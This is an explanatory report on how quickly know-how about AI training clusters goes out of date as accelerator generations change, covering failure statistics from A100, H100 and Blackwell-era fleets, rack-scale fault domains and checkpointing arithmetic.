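# New accelerator generations and how quickly training-infrastructure know-how goes out of date

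## What is a new accelerator generation, and why do large training runs fail?

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. The two best-known families are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A generation is one product step in such a family and includes the chip, its memory, its links to other chips, its cooling and its software. NVIDIA names its generations after scientists. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100 to Hopper, and the B200 and GB200 to Blackwell.

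Companies train large AI models on thousands of these chips at once, and the runs break down often. The engineers who repair them rely heavily on having seen the same fault before. New chip generations used to arrive about every two years and now come about every year, so this experience keeps going out of date. AI agents, which are models that read material, run commands and act on the results by themselves, could in principle do some of the same work. How much useful experience engineers or agents lose when the hardware changes depends on how a cluster works and how it fails.

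### Inside a training cluster

The basic unit is the node, a server that usually holds four or eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, network cards and storage. Since Blackwell, NVIDIA has also sold rack-scale systems, in which a whole cabinet of accelerators runs as one machine. "NVL72" in a product name means the rack has 72 GPUs.

Two networks connect the chips. The scale-up network joins accelerators inside a node or rack; NVIDIA's version is NVLink. The scale-out network joins nodes or racks across the building over InfiniBand or Ethernet, and is much slower. NVIDIA's description of its newest rack, Vera Rubin, on the reseller WWT's site, lists 14.4 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each tray of four GPUs and 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth for each GPU. NVLink figures count both directions. In one direction, each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second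 inside the rack and 0.2 outside it, a ratio of nine to one. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the scale-up group, and the size of that group shapes how they split a model across chips.

Training proceeds in steps that last seconds. In each step, every accelerator runs its share of the work, calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce the error, and exchanges these corrections with the others. They then all update the model and start the next step together. This method, called synchronous training, makes thousands of chips behave mathematically like one very large one, but they all have to wait for the slowest. A single slow node (a straggler) therefore slows the whole job. If a node fails, the rest wait for data that never arrives, until a timer expires and the job aborts.

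When a failure stops the run, everything the model has learned since the last save is lost, because it existed only in the accelerators' memory. Operators limit the damage by regularly saving checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model and its training state, to storage. After a failure, they replace the bad node with a spare, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps.

Engineers find the bad node using telemetry, the measurements and logs that machines report while running, such as temperatures, power draw, memory errors and the state of each link. NVIDIA's driver also logs a numbered Xid code when it detects certain GPU faults. Some faults, such as silent data corruption, leave no such trace. A chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, and the first sign may be an odd-looking training curve days later.

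### Why failures grow with size

Suppose that each of N servers fails independently of the others, at a constant rate r, and that any one failure stops the job. The chance that a given server survives for a time t is e^(−rt). The chance that all N survive is the product of N such terms, e^(−Nrt), which is exactly the survival curve of one machine with failure rate Nr. The mean time between failures (MTBF) of the job is therefore

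MTBF = 1 / (N r)

Suppose a training job runs on 2,000 servers, each of which fails once in 400 days on average, a rate most offices would consider excellent. The job would have 2,000/400 = 5 failures a day on average, or one every 4.8 hours. Its chance of running for a full day without an interruption would be e^(−5), or less than 1%. Doubling the number of servers would halve the interval to 2.4 hours, and restoring it to 4.8 hours would require making each server twice as reliable.

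The same quantities determine how often to save. If writing a checkpoint halts the job for a time δ, and the operator saves every τ hours, saving takes up a share δ/τ of the run. Failures occur on average halfway between two saves, so repeating lost work takes up roughly τ/(2 × MTBF). The total is smallest when τ = √(2 × δ × MTBF). With a one-minute save and an MTBF of 4.8 hours, the best interval is 24 minutes, and each kind of loss is about 4% of the run. Clusters that write checkpoints in the background lose less time.

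Repair time can easily outweigh both. If each failure in the example takes half an hour to detect, locate and restart from, the cluster is idle about 9% of the time. If the fault is unfamiliar and the search takes two hours, it is idle 29% of the time. The hardware is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes from what the people or programs on duty know. On a cluster of this size, that difference amounts to hundreds more idle servers, averaged over time.

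Both assumptions behind the formula are too simple. Servers do not fail independently when they share a power supply, a coolant loop or a switch, and a rack-scale system shares all of these among 72 GPUs. Nor is the rate constant. New equipment tends to fail more at first, as weak parts give out and the firmware is still changing, and then settles down. The value of r that an operator measured on the last generation is therefore only a guess for the next one. (Operators have published real failure rates for the A100 and H100, and they vary a good deal with the cluster.)

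### What changes from one generation to the next

The table lists the main NVIDIA and Google generations from 2020 to December 2026. Memory means high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks next to the chip.

| Generation | Announced | Memory per accelerator | Power per accelerator | Scale-up group | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | May 2020 | 40 GB, later 80 GB | 400 W | 8 | mostly air |
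| Google TPU v4 | May 2021 | 32 GB | 192 W (measured maximum) | 4,096 | liquid |
| NVIDIA H100 | March 2022 | 80 GB | 700 W | 8 | mostly air |
| Google TPU v5p | December 2023 | 95 GB | no official figure | 8,960 | liquid |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | 186 GB | 1,200 W | 72 | liquid |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | March 2025 | 288 GB | 1,400 W | 72 | liquid |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | April 2025 | 192 GB | about 10 MW for a full group | 9,216 | liquid |
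| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 288 GB | no official figure | 72 | liquid |
| Google TPU 8t | April 2026 | 216 GB | no official figure | 9,600 | liquid |

The two companies' group sizes are not directly comparable. Switches let any GPU in an NVLink group reach any other at full speed, whereas the training TPUs pass data from neighbor to neighbor along a grid.

From the A100 to the H100, the chip changed a great deal, but the server stayed much the same, with eight GPUs and usually fan cooling. NVIDIA (2022) put the gain in peak computing speed at about six times and attributed it to 22% more processing units, twice the speed per unit, another factor of two from a new 8-bit number format called FP8, and a clock about 1.3 times faster. Training in FP8 requires deciding which layers tolerate the lower precision and rescaling numbers to fit the format, and NVIDIA supplied a software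 and hardware "transformer engine" for this. The H100 also added a unit that moves large blocks of data without occupying the processor's threads, and a new level at which programmers can group those threads. Kernels, the small programs that each run one operation on the chip, still worked if they were written for the A100, but they left much of the new speed unused.

The same announcement described an NVLink switch system that would join up to 256 H100s across 32 nodes. It was not available with H100 systems at the time, and the eight-GPU node remained the normal unit during the Hopper years.

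The step to the GB200 was larger for the people who run the machines. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the announcement of the rack, called Oberon, to March 2024 and consider it more significant than that of a later specialized chip. The scale-up group grew from 8 GPUs to 72, and each rack contained about 5,000 copper cables, some two miles in total. Liquid cooling replaced air cooling, and NVIDIA's own Arm-based Grace processor replaced the usual x86 host. Technicians used to isolate faults by pulling out one server, but a fault could now be in a cable cartridge or switch tray that the whole rack depends on.

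GB300 uses the same rack, with 50% more memory, faster network cards and more power per chip. It is the smallest change in the table.

Vera Rubin also keeps the 72-GPU format, but it replaces nearly every chip. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison with GB300, lists six new chips, 2.74 times GB300's memory bandwidth, twice its NVLink speed within a rack and twice its network speed between racks. The amount of memory per GPU is unchanged. The cloud company Lambda lists it as 288 GB, now of the newer HBM4 type, with a bandwidth of about 22 terabytes per second. Faults occur in both memory and links, and here the memory technology is new and every link runs at a signaling speed that nobody has operated at scale before.

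Power is the least certain entry. Spheron, another cloud vendor, listed 2,300 watts per GPU and 166 kilowatts per rack, then withdrew both figures because it could find no primary source for them. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU or 180 kilowatts per rack, but a site's power budget normally includes shared equipment. The server maker Supermicro designs its cooling for up to 360 kilowatts per rack, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). That figure is a limit for the cooling equipment, so it is weak evidence of what the rack draws.

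### Where Vera Rubin stands

Customers have the new racks, though probably fewer than some analysts expected. In May 2026 NVIDIA said that production shipments would begin in the fall (EconoTimes, *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks*, 2026). Supermicro announced its first shipments in late September. On November 17 NVIDIA confirmed in its quarterly results that the system "has shipped", and its first-quarter sales were $20 billion, according to Shilov (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). But the broker Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for the Rubin family from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million and moved some deliveries into early 2027. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) attributes both changes to poor manufacturing yields for HBM4, scarce chip-packaging capacity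 and the racks' heavier cooling needs.

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. A natural explanation is that they already knew the rack, which has the same 72-GPU layout, liquid cooling and copper spine as two earlier products. If so, the shorter time is evidence that experience carries over when the rack design stays the same. But the figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the racks, and "into production" can mean that a rack passed its acceptance tests and started work, well before anyone knows how it behaves after three months under load.

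Early benchmark results show that a system is fast, but they too can reveal little about how it fails. EconoTimes also reported that 1,024 Rubin GPUs completed a standard training benchmark in 4.14 minutes. At four GPUs to a tray, that is 256 trays. At the invented rate of one failure per tray every 400 days, the chance of seeing even one failure in so short a run is about 1 in 540.

### The dispute over the Kyber rack

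Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was supposed to bring another new rack, Kyber, with 144 GPUs in one scale-up group. At its March 2026 conference, NVIDIA presented updates to Kyber, along with a still larger system, the NVL576, which joins several racks by optical links (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*).

On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA's Kyber rack had slipped by more than twelve months, to 2028. It attributed the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board with computing trays plugged into one side and switch trays into the other. The board replaces the more than 20,000 cables that a 144-GPU rack would otherwise need. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese account of the report, it has 78 layers, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together, and copper traces no more than 25 micrometers wide. NVIDIA had also prepared a fallback,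 two existing racks placed back to back, but dropped it after cloud customers objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that this leaves no proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond the Oberon rack.

*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported on July 10 that NVIDIA denied the Kyber rumor and said its product roadmap was unchanged. Five days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumor (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November the company again called its roadmap "on track", and Kerravala lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028.

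These statements conflict less than they seem to, because NVIDIA can keep to its chip roadmap even if the Kyber rack is late. It can sell Rubin Ultra in the Oberon rack, and SemiAnalysis expects it to. The claim of a delay is specific, while the denial, at least as reported, gave no engineering detail about the midplane. Some delay to Kyber is therefore more likely than not, but the question was still open in early December 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right, what the people who maintain clusters have learned about the Oberon rack since Blackwell will stay useful for at least another year.

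### Four kinds of know-how

Know-how here means any knowledge a person, team or program has that helps it build, run and repair a cluster. It comes in four kinds, which are easier to tell apart with a hypothetical fault. In this example, a job stalls at night, and one of 2,000 servers has logged a burst of errors on a link.

- **Physical principles.** The errors appear only when the rack is hot. Metal expands with heat and copper conducts less well, so a marginal connector or cable is a reasonable suspect.
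- **Diagnostic methods.** The engineer swaps the suspect cable with its neighbor's and watches whether the errors move with it. The procedure works on any machine with two interchangeable parts.
- **Facts about one product.** Somebody has to know what this particular error code means, what temperature the manufacturer allows, and which firmware version reports the error falsely.
- **Failure statistics for a fleet.** If reseating the cable cured nine of the last ten such cases, the engineer tries that first and skips an hour of testing.

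Copper behaves the same in a new accelerator generation, but every error code can change, and there are no past cases from the new hardware to learn from.

Rebuilding that count takes longer than the number of failures suggests. With k observed failures, the relative statistical uncertainty of a failure rate is about 1/√k, so measuring the rate to within 10% requires around 100 failures. The hypothetical cluster of 2,000 servers produces that many in 20 days. A pilot installation of 100 servers, which may be all that exists in the first months of a generation, needs 400 days, longer than the present gap between generations. Even on the large cluster, a fault that makes up 1% of failures appears once every 20 days on average, so gathering ten examples takes more than half a year.

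So an engineer facing a new generation has few past cases to recall. An agent has a closely related problem, because its underlying model learned from text written before its training ended, when hardly anyone had operated the new machine, let alone published an account of its faults. The engineer still knows the physics and the methods and can physically swap a cable, while the agent can read the entire manual and the logs of every server in the fleet within minutes of their becoming available. It is an empirical question which of these advantages is worth more in the first months of a generation, and for which faults. The records of the A100 and H100 are the best place to start answering it.

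## What changed in the failure record from the A100 to the H100?

Uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the A100, while several faults that had troubled A100 operators almost disappeared. The most direct evidence comes from Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois that runs both chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers the logs of Delta's 448 A100s for 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025, and of its 608 H100s for about the last 146 of those days. Records from Meta and Alibaba suggest that software and local conditions explain much of the difference, more than the new chip does.

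### The Delta comparison

The team searched the system logs for a dozen Xid codes that are serious according to NVIDIA's manuals and Delta's engineers. They left out two codes that usually come from bugs in users' programs. Because a failing GPU can log the same message repeatedly, they merged identical messages from the same GPU if they were no more than five seconds apart. They then compared the errors with the job scheduler's records and attributed a job's failure to an error if the error occurred in the 20 seconds before the failure.

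The A100 record covers 9.6 million GPU-hours and the H100 record covers 2.1 million. If nothing else had changed, each H100 figure in the table would be about 22% of the A100 figure.

| Fault | A100 errors | H100 errors | A100 jobs hit | H100 jobs hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| Onboard system processor | 3,857 | 3 | 31 | 0 |
| Power-management link | 77 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
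| NVLink | 1,922 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Memory-management unit | 8,863 | 1,737 | 3,543 | 126 |

(The range is there because one memory fault can log several codes.) The memory-management unit translates the addresses that programs use into physical ones. Its errors often come from faulty user code, so they are weak evidence about the chip, and their rate per GPU-hour hardly changed. Cui and colleagues name memory errors as the main cause of job failures on the H100s, but this is true only if you exclude the memory-management unit's errors, which ended 93 H100 jobs.

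### Memory errors grew with the memory

GPU memory stores extra check bits, which let the chip repair a single flipped bit but not two flipped bits in the same word. After a double-bit error, or repeated single-bit errors at one address, the driver retires the faulty row of memory and assigns a spare row, which takes over at the next reset.

Delta's A100s ran for 283,271 hours per GPU between uncorrectable errors and its H100s for 88,768 hours, an interval 3.2 times shorter. But each A100 there has 40 GB of memory and each H100 has 96 GB, or 2.4 times as much. Multiplying hours by gigabytes gives 11.3 million gigabyte-hours between errors for the A100 and 8.5 million for the H100. Per gigabyte, then, the interval shrank by only about a quarter, and the two factors together make up the whole change:

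2.4 × (11.3 / 8.5) ≈ 3.2

An engineer could have predicted most of this before the first H100 arrived. At the A100's rate per gigabyte, the H100s would have had 18 errors in the period, and they had 24. That difference may be chance. With 34 errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the H100's per-gigabyte error rate to the A100's runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, so the newer memory might even be slightly better. Cui and colleagues suggest that the newer memory is worse because it uses a lower signaling voltage and because its larger number of stacks makes it harder to get rid of heat. Both explanations are plausible, but the data do not yet show that there is a difference to explain.

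Errors also cluster, which adds to the uncertainty. The two H100 memory failures that the study describes in detail occurred on the same node, five days apart. The node was out of service for 19 hours after one and two minutes after the other.

Memory capacity predicted the total number of events fairly well, but not the mix of error types. Only one of the 34 A100 events was a double-bit error, compared with 17 of the 24 on the H100s. In 8 of the 24 H100 cases, the driver could not assign a spare row, which never happened on the A100s over a much longer period. Cui and colleagues conclude that the spares ran out, because both chips have at most 512 spare rows although the H100 has far more memory to protect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the entire H100 fleet logged only 16 successful replacements, far too few to use up 512 spares on any one GPU. The spares may have been used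 up before the period began, or one region of the memory may have run short while others had plenty.

On GPUs older than the A100, a memory error made the whole GPU unusable until it was reset. The A100 and H100 can instead end the affected program and take the bad memory page out of use, which NVIDIA calls containment. With row replacement and containment, Delta's H100s stayed usable after 92% of uncorrectable errors, though the running job usually still failed. *Leto* (2026) proposes a way to restart training on the surviving hardware, and it uses the fact that a replacement program can start on the same GPU without a reset after a contained error. An operator who learned on older chips to remove any node with a memory error would often be taking a working machine out of service.

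### Faults that almost vanished

The other half of Delta's record concerns the A100's GPU System Processor, whose weakness no specification sheet would have revealed. This small onboard processor takes over driver tasks from the server's main processor to save time, and on Delta it was the least reliable part of the chip. When it stopped responding, the GPU hung, and an engineer had to drain the node of jobs and reboot it. One such incident lasted 23 hours. Delta's engineers noticed that the errors coincided with heavy machine-learning benchmarks, and Amazon's cloud division advised its customers to turn the processor off, giving up some speed for stability.

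The 3,857 errors affected only 31 jobs, probably because a hung processor keeps logging errors until somebody reboots the node. Counting affected jobs is therefore safer, and the H100s still do better by that measure. At the A100s' rate, the H100s would have had about 7 jobs hit by system-processor errors, 9 by power-management errors and 18 by NVLink errors over their running time. The H100 record shows none of these. It also shows no cases of a fourth fault, in which the server loses contact with a GPU, but the A100s had only ten of these, so zero is unsurprising when only two would have been expected.

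The power-management fault on the A100s was a failed exchange between the GPU and the unit that sets its clock speed and voltage. In 88% of cases it led to a memory-management error within seconds, and 40 of the 41 jobs that encountered it failed. NVIDIA's developer manual does not highlight the fault, so a new engineer or an agent who had read only the manual would have underestimated it. They could have learned its importance only from the logs. That knowledge was of no use on the H100s, at least in the first five months.

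### Fewer errors, longer repairs

Counting every fault in the study, an H100 node ran for 292 hours between errors and an A100 node for 154. Availability was still about the same, at 99.3% for the H100 nodes and 99.4% for the A100 nodes, or nine to ten minutes of downtime a day for each. Slower repairs cancelled the H100's gain in reliability, since returning a node to service took 2.2 hours on average for the H100s and 0.88 hours for the A100s.

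Cui and colleagues do not explain the slower repairs. Unfamiliarity may be one reason, since the H100s were new to the site, but the repair time also includes the wait for other jobs on the node to finish, which may have been longer on the new machines. Slower repairs increase the number of spare GPUs Delta needs. The team simulated a month-long job on all 608 H100s and found that Delta would need 5% more GPUs as spares to keep the job running 99.9% of the time. Cutting recovery to five minutes would reduce this to 2%.

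### Chip, software or site?

Delta's comparison is unusually clean in some respects, because both groups of GPUs are liquid-cooled from the same water supply at similar temperatures and serve similar academic users. But Delta's H100s sit in GH200 superchips, modules that closely connect each GPU to an NVIDIA Grace processor, whereas most H100s elsewhere are on eight-GPU boards beside ordinary processors. Delta's H100s were also a little less busy, with an average utilization of 41% against 51% for the A100s. The drivers changed between the two periods, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that NVLink error logging may have changed too. They tested the links and found that they worked.

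The difference in the records' length matters most for rare faults, which may not occur within 146 days. Early-life failures matter too. Before Delta opened to users, the system as a whole had a critical error every nine minutes. After testing, replacements and software fixes, the interval rose to 84 minutes.

Meta's records help to separate failures caused by the chip from those with other causes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) followed two clusters of A100s for 11 months, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000. System-processor errors were a leading cause of job failures there in late 2023. The team traced them to a mistake in a new driver version, and a driver patch ended them without any change to the A100s.

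H100s were also affected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its largest model of that year on 16,384 H100s, attributes 17 interruptions in 54 days to the same processor. That is one per 1.25 million GPU-hours, nearly the same rate as in the smaller of the two A100 clusters (one per 1.3 million). So the fault seems to have become rarer on both chips as drivers improved, and Delta's H100s arrived late enough to benefit. By then, switching the processor off as advised would probably have reduced speed with no benefit.

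NVLink errors also look like a local problem. They ended an A100 job once every 224,000 GPU-hours on Delta, but only once every 2 to 4 million in Meta's A100 clusters. An engineer who moved from Delta to Meta in 2023 would have found much of their experience with such failures irrelevant, even though the chip was the same.

Even Meta's two clusters, built to the same design with the same 80 GB A100s, behaved differently. Large jobs had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day on one and 2.34 on the other. Meta also replaced GPUs about three times as often on the worse cluster, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that its workloads put more strain on them. That cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year as the leading cause changed. The driver bug was the main cause in late 2023. In spring 2024 it was failed connections to the file system, which became visible when engineers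 added a check for them. In early summer a handful of nodes with bad InfiniBand links drove the rate up again. A new check tends to raise the measured failure rate because it reveals faults that were already there, so a rising rate can reflect better detection.

Researchers at Meta kept their own lists of nodes to avoid, based on past trouble, but these lists excluded many nodes and correlated only weakly with actual failures. Kokolis and colleagues replaced them with a detector that combined 28 days of records, such as repair tickets, different Xid codes and failed jobs, to find what they call lemon nodes. It identified 40 nodes across the two clusters, and the failure rate of jobs with 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. The method would work on any chip, but a new cluster doesn't yet have the 28 days of records it uses.

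The strongest evidence against the H100 being more reliable is from Alibaba's cloud. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that an A100 there fails after about 400 days on average and an H100 after about 200. The paper does not define failure precisely or break the figures down by cause. Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, which is more than twice the rate per GPU-year for the H100, though six replacements are very weak evidence. A GPU can have fewer errors of the kinds on Delta's list and still need replacing more often.

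The definition of a failure matters a great deal. If we count every GPU-related interruption in the Llama 3 run, a single H100 would stop a job about once in nine years, compared with Alibaba's figure of 200 days. A difference in care could not plausibly explain a factor of 16 by itself. Alibaba must be counting many events that never stopped a job at Meta, or that Meta's checks caught before a job began, so it would be a mistake to use one fleet's number to plan spare parts for the other.

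### How the H100's own record changed

In the 54 days that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers, Meta's engineers logged 419 unexpected interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, 16,384 H100s are 2,048 servers, so the rate is

419 / (2,048 × 54) ≈ 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day

or one interruption about every three hours. Faulty GPUs were the leading cause, with 148 cases. That is 35% of the total, although the published table prints 30.1%.

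*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) includes the same kind of table for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. These were evidently H100s too, since the table lists the H100's type of memory. The overall rate had fallen to 2.3. Because the paper reports both that rate and the counts, readers can calculate the rate for each cause.

| Cause | Llama 3, cases | Llama 3, per 1,000 servers a day | Later job, cases | Later job, per 1,000 servers a day |
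|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU compute | 148 | 1.34 | 50 | 0.17 |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 | 0.65 | 155 | 0.53 |
| PCIe device | not listed | – | 122 | 0.41 |
| Software bug | 54 | 0.49 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 0.32 | 36 | 0.12 |
| Silent data corruption and numerical faults | 6 | 0.05 | 37 | 0.13 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.10 |
| All causes, including others | 419 | 3.79 | 678 | 2.30 |

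Memory failures moved to the top of the list even though their rate fell slightly, while the rate of faulty GPU compute fell to about an eighth of what it had been. Salpekar and colleagues credit their own earlier work on particular failure modes and a stricter policy of isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Weak chips will also have failed and left the fleet by then, which lowers failure rates for any operator, and the table can't show how much each effect contributed.

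Some of the improvement may come from relabeling. PCIe is the standard connection between the parts inside a server, and the new "PCIe device" category includes GPUs that reported certain hardware errors. Some of these might have counted as faulty GPUs in 2024. But even if all 122 cases in the category were counted under GPU compute, the GPU compute rate would be 0.58, still less than half the earlier rate.

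The GPU's compute circuits caused 35% of interruptions during the Llama 3 run and 7% during the later job. An engineer who suspected them first, or an agent that had learned about H100 failures from the Llama 3 paper, would have been right far less often in the later job. Know-how about which part to suspect went out of date within one chip generation, largely because engineers had acted on it. New faults also appeared in systems with the same chip. Many of the drive failures came from a firmware bug that switched the drives to read-only, which experience with GPUs would not have suggested.

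Meta's figures also support the memory calculation. Standard H100s have 80 GB of memory, like the A100s in Meta's two research clusters, so their failure rates should be similar if capacity is what matters. The A100 clusters had one memory failure per 400,000 and 234,000 GPU-hours, and the H100 jobs had one per 295,000 and 365,000. Capacity is a good guide to how a fleet's memory failures will change, but it is a poor guide to how many there will be, because rates differ between operators. Delta's H100s logged a memory error every 89,000 GPU-hours, more than three times as often as Meta's, with only a fifth more memory. Delta counted errors and Meta counted interrupted jobs, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

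At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, which implies nearly three times the rate per server. They do not explain the difference. A job of that size spans several buildings and depends on far more network equipment, so assuming that failures grow in proportion to the number of servers may be too optimistic.

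Most failures are now handled automatically. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The later job reached 95% to 97%. For jobs that hang, Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that finds the GPU that all the others are waiting for. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. The tool follows the order of communication between GPUs and needs no list of known chip faults, so it should remain useful on new chip generations longer than a table of causes would.

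Faults that produced wrong numbers were harder to trace. The later job had 37 interruptions from silent data corruption and similar numerical faults, which engineers eventually traced to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to find the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They have since built a test that repeats the same training steps on one server and checks that the results are identical, as they should be on a healthy machine.

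## What new faults came with Blackwell and rack-scale systems?

In an eight-GPU H100 server, the GPUs and the switches that connect them sit on one circuit board, so a broken switch affects at most eight GPUs. An NVL72 rack spreads the same kinds of parts over 27 trays, and a fault in a shared component can affect all 72 GPUs. Blackwell also introduced new error codes, and nobody had past cases of them to consult.

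### What each part can take down

NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 User Guide* (2025) describes a rack with 18 compute trays, each holding four GPUs and two Grace processors, and nine switch trays, each holding two NVLink switch chips. Connectors at the back of the trays plug into cartridges of copper cable, known together as the backplane. The newer GB300 rack has the same layout. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GPU in that rack has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip.

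| Part of the rack | GPUs that a fault affects | Eight-GPU H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 4 | 8, the whole server |
| Switch chip | all 72 lose 6% of their NVLink bandwidth | 8 lose 22% or 28% |
| Copper cartridge | from one GPU to many | no cartridge |
| Power shelves and bus bar | up to 72 | 8, as each server has its own supplies |
| Coolant manifold | up to 72 | usually none, as fans cool the server |
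| NVLink control software | up to 72 | up to 8 |
| Memory-sharing service | up to 72 | not needed |

By NVIDIA's description, each H100 in an eight-GPU server has 18 links, the same number as a Blackwell GPU. Nine of these servers therefore have 1,296 links, as many as one NVL72 rack. The H100's links never leave the board, but every link in the rack leaves its compute tray through a connector, runs through a cartridge and enters a switch tray through another connector. Any of these joints can be dirty, bent or loose. The cables are passive, meaning they contain no electronics, so only the chips at either end can report a problem.

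This makes it hard to find the cause of a single bad link. The server maker Lenovo advises its GB300 customers that an "Unknown" link status can indicate a problem with the GPU, the switch tray or the cable cartridge. If all 72 GPUs lose their link to the same switch chip, that chip is the most likely cause, but if one GPU loses one link, the fault could be at either end or anywhere between. A technician can then swap two compute trays and see whether the error moves.

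For a time, even that test could mislead. NVIDIA's *Improvements*, a list of fixes for GB300 systems, includes a fix for a bug in the rack's management software. After a tray swap, the software kept outdated GPU records and did not correctly detect the new GPUs. A technician who didn't know about the bug could easily have blamed the cartridge.

The rack's power is better protected than its cooling. The rack needs about 120 kilowatts and each of its eight power shelves can draw 33, so any four are enough, although all eight feed a shared bus bar. For cooling, all the trays depend on one pair of manifolds. The trays contain leak detectors, but NVIDIA's *Known Issues* list for the GB200 warns that when a detector's voltage goes out of range, the detector's status changes to "degraded" but its voltage sensor's status does not change. A monitoring program that checks only the sensor's status would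 miss the warning.

### Software that spans the trays

The 72 GPUs need software running on every tray to work as one group. A controller on one of the nine switch trays maps the links and sets the routes. A second service, which runs on all the compute trays, lets GPUs in different trays use each other's memory. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* warns that if this service is not running on one tray, it never becomes ready on the other 17. Programs that need the service then can't run, even if all the GPUs are healthy. An eight-GPU server can't fail this way because one operating system controls all its GPUs.

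Restarting part of a rack is risky too. With separate servers, engineers learn to reboot only the machine that has failed, but on a GB200 rack that habit can turn a small repair into a large one. If some of the rack's switch trays reboot, even in an orderly way, while a job is using the switches to add up numbers in transit, later GPU resets can fail, and the operator may have to cut power to the whole rack. In a milder case, the same kind of traffic fails after a partial reboot until the operator restarts the NVLink controller. As an alternative, NVIDIA advises rebooting all the switch trays together.

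NVIDIA also lists hangs, with no error code to look up, during communication tests across two or more racks. The cause is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. NVIDIA lists no workaround before a future version of the communication library.

### The first large runs

In August 2025, 17 months after NVIDIA announced the GB200 NVL72 rack, even the most advanced laboratories and cloud companies could not yet complete a large training run on it (Patel and Nishball, 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*). The copper backplane stayed unreliable even after extensive burn-in (running new equipment under load so that weak parts fail early). Operators also complained that the tools for tracing backplane errors were inadequate. Patel and Nishball asked NVIDIA to improve the tools and to demand stricter tests from the companies that assemble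 the racks.

They thought the GB200's start was only slightly slower than that of earlier generations and expected large improvements by the end of 2025. Their own H100 measurements give some reason to expect this. On 128 H100s training a standard model, the share of peak arithmetic speed used for training rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone, and that was already the H100's second year of mass deployment.

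NVIDIA has since provided automated health checks for GB200 trays, racks and whole systems. Public failure figures are harder to find. @Scale's *Experience Productionizing and Operating GB200 clusters* (2026), an abstract of an industry talk, covers the start-up of a large cluster, rack testing and slow nodes, but gives no failure rates.

The best record is for the GB300. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes training a model with 501 billion parameters. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. The cluster was busy with other things for 1.7 of those days. In the remaining 20.2 days, the job had to recover 103 times, or once every 4.7 hours:

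103 / (6.144 × 20.2) ≈ 0.83 recoveries per 1,000 GPUs a day

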